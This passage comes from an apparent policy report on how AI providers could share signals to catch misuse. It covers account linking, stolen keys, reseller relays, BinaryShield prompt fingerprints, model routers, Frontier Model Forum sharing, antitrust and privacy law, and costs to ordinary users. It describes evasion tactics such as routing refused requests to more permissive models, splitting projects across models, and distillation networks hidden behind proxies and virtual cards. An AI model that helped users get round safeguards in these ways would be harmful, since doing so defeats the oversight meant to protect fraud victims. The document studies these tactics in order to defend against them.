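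Payment details can link accounts under different names. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Virtual cards can make payments harder to match because they can give each account a different card number. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's later campaign used virtual cards and disposable email addresses.

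Matching accounts across providers shows who holds them but not what they are used for, and many honest developers pay several AI companies. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of freelancers, probably in Russia, who were building software for an armed drone swarm. Eight of the nine accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. A second provider that received the names behind all nine would need its own evidence before treating any of those people as misusers.

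#### Network infrastructure

Accounts may also share internet addresses or servers. Anthropic used these and technical details attached to the requests to attribute the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February. For the dating-app network, it published several web domains, the address of a server that relayed the studio's requests, and the names of some apps. Other providers can search their records for these.

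Evidence of this kind goes out of date. Anthropic observed the relay server in April and published its address in September. By then, a company that keeps prompts for 30 or 55 days would have deleted those it received from the server in April, though it might still have connection records. Anthropic also gave details directly to the other AI companies involved, which was presumably faster.

An IP address can also point to the wrong person. Alibaba's accounts used residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections, so a provider that blocked every address on a shared list could cut off innocent households.

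#### Stolen keys

*Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the login security company Okta, analysed data that criminals stole from 5,871 infected machines and released in August 2026. The data included dozens of working API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip the password and any second login check.

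A thief who finds one provider's key on a machine may find other providers' keys there too. The provider that notices the theft could tell the others which customer is affected, and they could cancel that customer's keys and review recent activity. This is probably the easiest signal to share, because the customer benefits. But if the thief uses one victim's key at one provider and another victim's key at a second, an alert about the first victim won't show that the same thief is using both.

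A stolen credential may also have more than one user. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, a guide for defenders from Amazon's cloud business, describes thieves who take over a customer's cloud account and sell access to its AI models.

#### Reseller relays

A relay that offers several companies' models leaves traces at each company. MiniMax, through a shell company, ran a relay that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic and OpenAI could each look for the relay's accounts on their own service, then compare results to find accounts that one of them had missed.

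Monitoring across providers could help because relays replace accounts quickly. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread across Anthropic's own service and cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Google Cloud also describes automated systems that register accounts and exploit free trials. Anthropic now tries to trace such activity to an organisation and act against all of its accounts together.

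After finding a relay, providers still have to work out who its customers are. Some accounts in the Alibaba campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Other customers may have no harmful purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, attributes part of the demand to researchers in countries where the official services aren't available and to students who can't afford them.

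#### Alerts about a named campaign

An alert can give another provider context that its own records lack. For example, Anthropic knew that the dating apps were passing off AI personas as real people, and it shared the relevant details with the companies whose models filled the other roles. Shared information can also confirm an existing suspicion. In some of the February distillation cases, industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms.

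An alert may need to arrive within hours. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Project Aurora could search a pool of everyone's payments, but AI providers have no such pool of requests, so someone has to become suspicious before there is an alert to send.

### BinaryShield's fingerprints

Providers could also compare the content of requests, but prompts may contain medical details, trade secrets or other private information. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a way to share a scrambled fingerprint of a suspicious prompt instead of the prompt itself. Gill and colleagues designed it for separate AI services inside one organisation, such as their employer, Microsoft, where privacy rules can stop one service from sharing its users' prompts with another.

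When a service flags a prompt, BinaryShield processes it in four steps:

1. It replaces personal details with general labels. "Tell Maria Lopez that her withdrawal is delayed" becomes "Tell PERSON that her withdrawal is delayed".
2. An embedding model turns the text into a vector, as in the clustering monitors described earlier.
3. It replaces each positive number in the vector with 1 and every other number with 0. For example, (0.6, −0.2, 0.1, −0.8) becomes 1010. This keeps the sign of each number but discards its size, which makes the original text harder to recover.
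4. It randomly flips some of the bits, so nobody can be sure that any particular bit is genuine.

The probability of keeping a bit unchanged is:

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

A smaller α means more noise and more privacy. At α = 2, p is about 0.88, so BinaryShield flips roughly 12% of the bits, or about 92 bits in a 768-bit fingerprint.

The service sends the fingerprint to the others, which compare it with fingerprints of their own past prompts. They count the positions where two fingerprints differ (the Hamming distance) and treat a small enough count as a match. Two random 768-bit fingerprints differ in about 384 positions. If two services independently add noise to the same prompt at α = 2, their fingerprints differ in about 161. In one of the tests, the best cut-off for a match was 276. A service that finds matches reports only how many there are.

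#### Test results

Gill and colleagues tested whether the fingerprints could recognise altered versions of jailbreaks and similar attacks. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of matches that are correct with the share of true matches found, and is 1 for a perfect system. When a language model paraphrased the whole prompt, BinaryShield scored 0.94, while SimHash, an older technique that depends more on exact wording, scored 0.77. Both scored close to 1 when the model changed no more than ten words.

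In a more realistic test, the researchers hid paraphrased attacks among real chatbot messages, for a total of 100,000 entries, and searched for each attack using the fingerprint of another version. The correct entry came first 79.2% of the time and was among the top five 92.9% of the time. Ordinary embeddings, which don't protect privacy, were more accurate, at 85.3% and 96.5%, but BinaryShield was about 38 times faster, completing 968 searches in 0.38 seconds.

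These tests were easier than real monitoring. Every attack in the large test had a counterpart to find, so the results don't show how often a search would return a false match when no counterpart exists. The F1 test did include innocent pairs, but the two prompts in each pair were unrelated. Two honest brokers who ask for the same withdrawal notice would be much harder to distinguish from one misuser who asks twice. All the prompts were in English.

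#### Sharing fingerprints between companies

The fingerprints quickly become less useful as privacy increases. In a collection of 50,000 entries, the correct result came first only 44% of the time at α = 1, and never at α = 0.1, where more noise is added. Gill and colleagues suggest a setting of 2 to 2.5 for sharing inside an organisation, which already has other protections. Competing companies would probably want more noise, so they would find fewer matches.

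The formal privacy guarantee is also weaker than it may appear, because α limits the privacy loss for each bit separately. Under the standard rules of differential privacy, these limits add up, so at α = 2 the limit for a 768-bit fingerprint is 1,536, which is far too high to be meaningful. In practice, privacy depends on how hard it is to reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint, which Gill and colleagues didn't test. Competing providers would also have to use the same embedding model, since vectors from different models can't be compared directly.

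Fingerprints seem most useful against fallback routing. The first company could share a fingerprint of the request it refused, and the second could recognise the request when it arrives. Fingerprints are less useful against splitting, because the parts of one fraud may not resemble each other. BinaryShield also shares fingerprints only of prompts that a service has flagged, so it would never share one of an ordinary request for a customer portal.

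### Companies that already see several models' traffic

Model-routing services, which let customers use many companies' models through one account, could connect requests to different models without waiting for the models' developers to cooperate. If one model refused the fraudster's request and the fraudster used the same service to send it to a more permissive model, both requests would come from the same account.

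OpenRouter, one such service, doesn't store prompts or answers by default, but it does store details such as each request's length and how long the answer took. OpenRouter might use these to spot a very short answer from one model followed by a request of the same length to another, which could be fallback routing. But a customer might also switch because the first model was slow or gave a poor answer, and OpenRouter couldn't tell the reason without the text.

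OpenRouter's rule against storing prompts has exceptions. Customers can choose to have their prompts logged, and some models are available only on terms that let OpenRouter or the model's provider keep any request to prevent abuse, though customers can exclude those models. OpenRouter also checks all requests for child sexual abuse material as they pass through, even for customers with zero data retention. A router can therefore inspect content without storing everything, but it would need to keep some record of a request to connect it with one made a week later.

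#### Cloud hosts

Businesses also use several companies' models through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers both Claude and OpenAI's models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that Amazon stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and checks it automatically for abuse, though eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, Amazon stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged. It doesn't share the stored prompts and answers with Anthropic or OpenAI.

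Amazon may therefore be able to make connections that neither developer can. However, its storage rule for OpenAI models doesn't cover the open-weight ones. If a customer combined Claude with one of those, Amazon would have a record of Claude's work but might not have one of the weaker model's.

Microsoft and Anthropic divide the information differently on Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft says that Anthropic runs Claude there and processes the data. Microsoft manages customers' identities and billing, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, its documentation site. Linking a suspicious request to a verified customer may therefore require information from both companies.

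The companies are losing access to some of this information. Anthropic's planned system will leave business customers' conversations in the customers' own cloud accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing can keep data on the customer's machines, or store it with OpenAI under an encryption key that the customer controls. OpenAI could perhaps share the safety signal it receives, but another provider would have no prompt to compare with its own.

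### Four situations

Suppose the investment fraudster uses a strong model to build the customer portal but still needs a phone script full of false promises. What providers can detect depends on who writes the script and who shares information.

| Situation | Records that exist | What providers could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Both providers share | The portal and the script | That both belong to one project, if something links them |
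| Only the strong model's provider shares | The portal and the script | A match at the weaker model's provider, if it checks the alert |
| The weak model runs locally | The portal | Suspicious activity on strong models |
| A person does the last step | The portal | Suspicious activity on strong models |

Sharing in both directions helps most because the weaker model's provider sees the incriminating requests. It might notice the false promises and send an alert with the name of the fake firm or a code for the customer's identity. The strong model's provider, which would otherwise have little reason to investigate, could then find the portal, close the account and look for other portals by the same customer.

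This requires somebody to monitor the weaker model. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) points out that companies often host open-weight models such as Qwen and Kimi for their customers and want to avoid enabling large-scale misuse. These companies can check requests just as the developer of a closed model can.

If only the strong model's provider shares information, it can warn others about a refused request, a relay or a group of banned accounts. The weaker model's provider might act on the warning but wouldn't report back what it found. An ordinary request for a portal wouldn't produce a warning. One-way sharing therefore works better against fallback routing than against a carefully split project.

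#### When no second provider is involved

When the weak model runs on the fraudster's laptop, there is no account, payment or prompt to match against the strong model's records. Strong-model providers can still pool their customer records, which would help if the fraudster got the portal from one and the account statements from another. But they would have only the innocent-looking requests, which by the two-worlds argument could equally have come from honest brokers.

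The strong model's provider can sometimes see evidence of work done elsewhere. For example, Anthropic could see the Chinese defence researcher connecting software to a local model, but not what the model did next. Anthropic also banned a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group had already built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude.

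If the fraudster writes the script by hand, much as the dating studio had people make its video calls, that step uses no AI model, not even a local one. Evidence of such steps is more likely to come from victims, banks or app stores. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the names the studio had published its apps under, which could help the two companies find other apps from the same publisher.

### How much a second provider's flag helps

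When misuse is rare, false flags can far outnumber true ones, as in bank monitoring. Suppose 10 million people have accounts with the same two providers, and 100 of them misuse both. The first provider's detector catches 80% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 80 misusers and about 50,000 innocent people, so about one flag in 626 is correct.

Now suppose the second provider has an equally accurate detector whose errors are independent of the first. If the providers investigate only people whom both detectors flag, they are left with:

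- misusers: 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64
- innocent people: about 10,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 250

About one flag in five is now correct, a rate human investigators can manage. But the providers miss 36 misusers instead of 20. If they investigated everyone either detector flagged, they would catch 96 misusers but would also have to check almost 100,000 innocent people.

The result depends on the detectors' error rates. Alfano and colleagues set a 5% limit for their cyber-misuse detector, ten times the rate in this example, though their limit applied to records rather than accounts. If two independent detectors each wrongly flagged 5% of innocent accounts, about 25,000 innocent people would have flags from both.

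The calculation also assumes that misusers leave evidence at both providers. Someone who combines a strong model with one run locally won't get a second flag, however accurate the detectors are. A rule that required two flags would let that person through even if the first provider had good evidence.

#### Why the errors are not independent

Detectors at different providers are likely to make mistakes about the same people. A security researcher who asks one model how an attack works may ask another model the same thing, and both requests may look malicious. The same can happen to a biologist who studies dangerous viruses. The providers may also use similar detectors, since many of the most popular ones are free to download.

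Suppose 60,000 of the 10 million people are security researchers or biologists, and each detector wrongly flags half of them. That accounts for 30,000 of each detector's 50,000 false flags. The other 20,000 are spread across everyone else, about 0.2% of whom are wrongly flagged.

| Group | Innocent people | Flagged by one detector | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security researchers and biologists | 60,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
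| Everyone else | about 9.94 million | 20,000 | about 40 |

Each detector is as accurate overall as before, but the two together now wrongly flag about 15,000 people instead of 250. Only about one flag in 235 is correct, and nearly all the false flags fall on people whose work is legitimate. The real overlap could be larger, because this example assumes that the two detectors' mistakes are independent within each group. A researcher who sends both providers the same question will probably get the same result from both.

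A second flag is therefore more informative if it comes from a different kind of evidence. A security researcher may set off two cyberattack classifiers, but is less likely to be paying with a card that also paid for a group of banned accounts. Even these signals can overlap. A biologist in a country without official access might ask about a dangerous virus through a reseller relay, which would make both the question and the account look suspicious.

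## Who may share what, and at what cost to ordinary users

A second provider's flag is only useful if one company is allowed to tell the other about it. Laws in the United States and Singapore set out when banks may share information about a suspicious customer. AI companies have a voluntary agreement and some direct contacts, but there is a lot of uncertainty about what they may legally share.

### What AI companies share now

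The main arrangement is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023. All its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it is restricted to members and meant for major risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It covers three kinds of information:

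- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it, including details of possible attackers
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help build a weapon

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also allows members to use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring, test their models or build profiles of attackers.

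In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this led to concrete improvements at member companies. The Forum gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how much misuse the agreement has helped to catch.

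#### Whether customer data is included

Details of "potential threat actors" could include the name on an account. But the Forum's published descriptions don't mention customers' names, payment records or conversations, so it isn't clear whether members exchange any of these under the agreement.

The definitions also leave out much output laundering. The investment fraudster is a paying customer who asks for a portal. That is neither unauthorised access nor manipulation, and the Forum does not name fraud as a risk. A member could warn the others that people split up projects, but the agreement gives it no obvious basis for naming this customer. A relay that disguises its users' locations fits the definition of a threat much better.

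Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect covert distillation. Such campaigns use thousands of accounts, so a useful warning would probably have to include some account or network details.

Direct notices between companies are the clearest evidence that they share information about particular users. OpenAI's tip about repeat offenders led Anthropic to the influence campaign in Kenya, and Anthropic gave other AI companies details of the dating-app network. These notices can be fast and specific, but they depend on one company deciding that another needs to know.

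#### Who is outside the agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's six members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). As of September, the Forum's news page had announced no membership changes since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. SpaceXAI, OpenRouter and the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models are therefore not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

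This is a serious gap for output laundering, because the provider of the weaker model is the one that sees the incriminating requests. Amazon and Microsoft are partial exceptions, since both also host other companies' models. A small company that rents out an uncensored model is unlikely to join, and might ignore any warning it got.

#### Proposed sharing centres

Several industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which collects warnings from companies and passes them on to others in the industry. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes one for AI, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, in which frontier developers and national security agencies would exchange threat intelligence. The paper is mainly concerned with attackers who secretly tamper with a model, for instance by poisoning its training data. A centre that also handled misuse by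 customers would need a wider remit and much stronger privacy rules.

Meserole, who runs one of the existing channels, argues against creating new ones because it would be faster to build on those that companies already trust. That seems right for jailbreaks, which the Forum's members already exchange. It is less convincing for misuse split between strong and weak models, because companies outside the Forum hold most of the missing information.

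Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body is modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It could set common rules on how much evidence a warning needs, though passing on warnings is a separate job.

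### Competition law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by their effects under the "rule of reason". A warning about a stolen API key is unlikely to raise prices or reduce choice. Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), have said that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

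Other exchanges would be riskier. Sharing a list of one company's biggest customers would help its competitors win them over. If six companies agreed never to serve a particular reseller, the reseller could call it a boycott. It is probably safer for companies to share evidence and then decide separately what to do about it.

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

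The case is about the pace of development, so a ruling against the companies would not by itself make it illegal to share warnings about misuse. But it may make their lawyers more nervous about any contact between competitors.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The FTC's chair questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors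 (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

#### What antitrust experts recommend

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts in *AI & Antitrust* whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several mentioned business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

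One expert argued that a Supreme Court decision may prevent the agencies from excusing a loss of competition because it brings another benefit, such as safety. That is a bigger obstacle to a slowdown than to sharing warnings, since companies can warn each other about a relay without competing less. Another expert noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. An AI company could do the same by labelling a cheap reseller dangerous.

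The lawyer Miller thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Meserole wants clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The antitrust agencies could include it in their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000 and were revising in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A short statement covering stolen keys, relays and banned accounts would probably reduce misuse more than a broad exemption, and would be easier to defend.

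### Privacy law and promises to customers

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for passing on personal data. Preventing fraud can count as a "legitimate interest", but the company must show that the sharing is necessary and that the person's rights don't outweigh it. This is easier to show for a payment card linked to 50 banned accounts than for a conversation in which someone discusses an illness. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so a provider could violate it by automatically closing accounts whenever a competitor sent it a name.

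In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing their contents. It gives them more freedom to share customer records, such as names, with other private companies. It is unclear how far the Act covers conversations with an AI model.

Contracts can restrict sharing more than the law does. A bank that uses a strong model to summarise complaints has a duty to keep them private, and may have chosen the provider for its promise of confidentiality. The provider could add an exception to that promise for suspected misuse, but some hospitals and law firms might then choose another provider.

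#### Finding shared customers without exchanging lists

Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. In a simplified example of one version, company A chooses the secret number 2, company B chooses 5, and both have banned someone whose passport has the code 3.

1. A raises the code to the power of its secret number, 3² = 9, and sends the result to B.
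2. B raises that to the power of its own secret number, 9⁵ = 59,049.
3. B does the same with its own list, starting with 3⁵ = 243, and sends that to A.
4. A squares it, 243² = 59,049.

The final numbers match because the order of the two steps doesn't matter. A passport with the code 4 would produce 1,048,576 and match nothing. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that is impractical to reverse, so neither company can work out the other's unmatched entries.

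This protects customers who are on only one list. It doesn't check whether anyone deserves to be on a list, and a company could add names just to find out whether a competitor had banned them.

### US protections for sharing cyber threats

Companies have more legal certainty when they share technical signs of a cyberattack. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from lawsuits over such sharing if they follow its rules, and it includes an antitrust exemption. An AI company could probably rely on it to warn others about a server used in a break-in. A warning about a fake investment firm's phone script, or about a worrying biology question, probably wouldn't qualify.

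Even this protection is temporary. The law briefly lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown, and a stopgap bill extended it only until 11 December 2026 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to use the defence bill to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*), but a standoff over renewal had already lasted more than a year (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

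If the law lapsed, companies could still share information, but they would lose the law's protection. AI companies that want lasting rules on misuse would be asking Congress for a broader law than the one it has struggled to renew.

### The case for identity checks and reporting duties

Sharing a warning about a banned user achieves little if that person can return under a new name. The operator of the research platform that rerouted refused requests was back within days. Identity checks would make this harder and give companies reliable identities to match. Several proposals would subject AI to rules like those for banks.

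#### The 2023 proposal for compute providers

Egan and Heim proposed identity checks for customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. The threshold would initially be about the amount used to train GPT-4. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, so the checks would affect very few customers. The cloud company would verify the customer's owners and directors, ask what the computing power was for, and report customers who matched risk profiles set by the government. It could measure usage from its billing records without reading anyone's data.

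Egan and Heim expected some customers to imitate structuring by splitting their purchases among cloud companies to stay below the threshold. If the threshold were 10 million hours of chip use, for example, a customer could buy 4 million hours from each of three companies, using 12 million in total but staying below the threshold at each. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the companies to share information while protecting privacy, and asked the government to explain how the companies could do so under antitrust law.

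The proposal covers training large models, so it would not catch someone who runs a small model on a laptop or one rented server. Egan and Heim deliberately left such uses out, because a threshold low enough to cover every model would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. They also suggested lighter checks for all cloud customers, building on a 2021 executive order. With those checks, an investigator might learn who rented the server used to write the fraudster's phone script, but not what the model wrote.

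Banking history suggests that such rules also need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, banks widely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators didn't enforce them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

#### An existing duty to report

US law already requires AI companies to report child sexual abuse material (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026, *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*). The reports go to a specialised hotline, which also gives companies digital fingerprints of known material so they can look for copies.

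This is a useful precedent because the material is illegal whoever has it, so a confirmed match is strong evidence by itself, whereas a request for a customer portal is not. A duty to report "suspicious" AI use would need a much clearer trigger, such as an attempt to get help with a biological weapon. The Forum warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find. It also warns that companies will share less voluntarily if sharing can trigger a duty to report, so a badly designed law could weaken existing arrangements.

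### What ordinary users could lose

#### Private conversations

People ask AI models about their health, their marriages and their legal problems. Identity checks would attach a verified name to those conversations, and a reporting duty would give companies a reason to read more of them. As a result, someone with an embarrassing but harmless question might not ask it.

Egan and Heim's proposal largely avoids this problem because a cloud company can measure computing power without seeing what the customer does with it. A provider looking for output laundering has to examine the text itself, since most of the evidence is there. Bank-style rules would therefore reduce privacy much more for chatbot users than for customers who order large amounts of computing power.

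#### Losing several services at once

A wrongful ban from one AI service is a nuisance if the user can switch to another, but sharing between companies could remove that option. Suppose four companies each wrongly ban 1,000 different people a year, and all of these people use all four services.

| Rule | Accounts wrongly closed |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 4,000 |
| Each company reviews the others' bans and copies one wrongful ban in ten | 5,200 |
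| Every company copies every ban | 16,000 |

All 4,000 people lose all four services if companies copy each other's bans automatically, but most lose only one if each company reviews the case separately. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real one would probably be higher for security researchers and biologists, whose honest work looks suspicious to every company. A reviewer who knows that a competitor has already banned someone may also agree too readily.

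#### Small providers

Banks and other financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, according to figures cited by Egan and Heim. Egan and Heim set their own threshold high partly so that only large companies would have to pay for compliance. Rules that covered every company offering an AI model would make small companies pay too. A start-up with five employees can't easily check passports, keep secure records and answer appeals, so strict rules could leave users with fewer companies to choose from.

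Exempting small providers would reduce the burden, but a fraudster could then use an exempt company for the incriminating part of a project. One compromise would require small companies to act on specific warnings, such as a list of stolen keys, but not to verify every customer.

#### Moving to unmonitored models

Egan and Heim warn that strict rules in one country could send customers who value privacy to countries with looser rules. AI users, including honest ones, could also switch to a model that nobody monitors.

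How much identity checks hinder a misuser depends on which part of the project they disrupt. If the fraudster won't show a passport and has to build the portal with a weaker model, the portal will probably be worse. But if the checks apply only to the weak model that writes the phone script, the fraudster can run a similar model at home and lose almost nothing. Identity checks therefore make most sense for the strongest models and the most dangerous subjects, which is roughly where companies have begun to use them.

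### Comparing the safeguards

Several safeguards could reduce the harm to innocent users, but each has a cost.

| Safeguard | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum evidence before sharing | Stops companies from passing on mere suspicions | Misses people who leave little evidence at each company |
| Separate review by the recipient | Stops one company's mistake from spreading automatically | Takes time, and the recipient may have little evidence of its own |
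| Review by an outside body | Can catch errors that the companies have no incentive to admit | Shows private conversations to more people |
| Notice and appeal | Lets users explain what they were doing | Tells misusers that someone has noticed them |

Singapore's COSMIC platform combines the first two and also gives customers a chance to explain themselves. The Forum's published descriptions include limits on how members can use shared information, but they don't mention any way for a user to find out about a warning or challenge it. That omission matters little while members exchange jailbreaks but would become very important if they began to exchange users' names.

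Separate review seems the most important of these safeguards, because it prevents the worst outcome in the example above and probably also lowers the antitrust risk. It is weakest against output laundering. Even with a good warning, the strong model's provider may find only a harmless portal in its records, and would then have to trust the other company's evidence or do nothing. In that case, an outside reviewer who could see both companies' records would be more useful.

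Appeals are harder to design because a biologist can clear up a misunderstanding only if the company explains what looked wrong, and the same explanation would help a misuser avoid detection next time. Banks must not tell customers about suspicious activity reports. An AI company could instead tell a banned user the general subject of the concern, such as biology or fraud, and let an independent reviewer see the details.

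Corrections also have to reach everyone who received the warning. If every company copied every ban and the original companies later reversed 1,600 of the 4,000 wrongful bans, those 1,600 people would get one account back but stay locked out of three others. Warnings could expire after a few months unless renewed, which would also remove network addresses that now belong to someone else.

The protection users need depends on what the recipient does with a warning. Cancelling a stolen key helps its owner, so companies can share reports of stolen keys at once. Asking another company to search its own records for a relay's server does little harm if the warning is wrong. Closing a named person's account can make them lose their work, so it should require evidence from more than one source, a human decision and a way to appeal.
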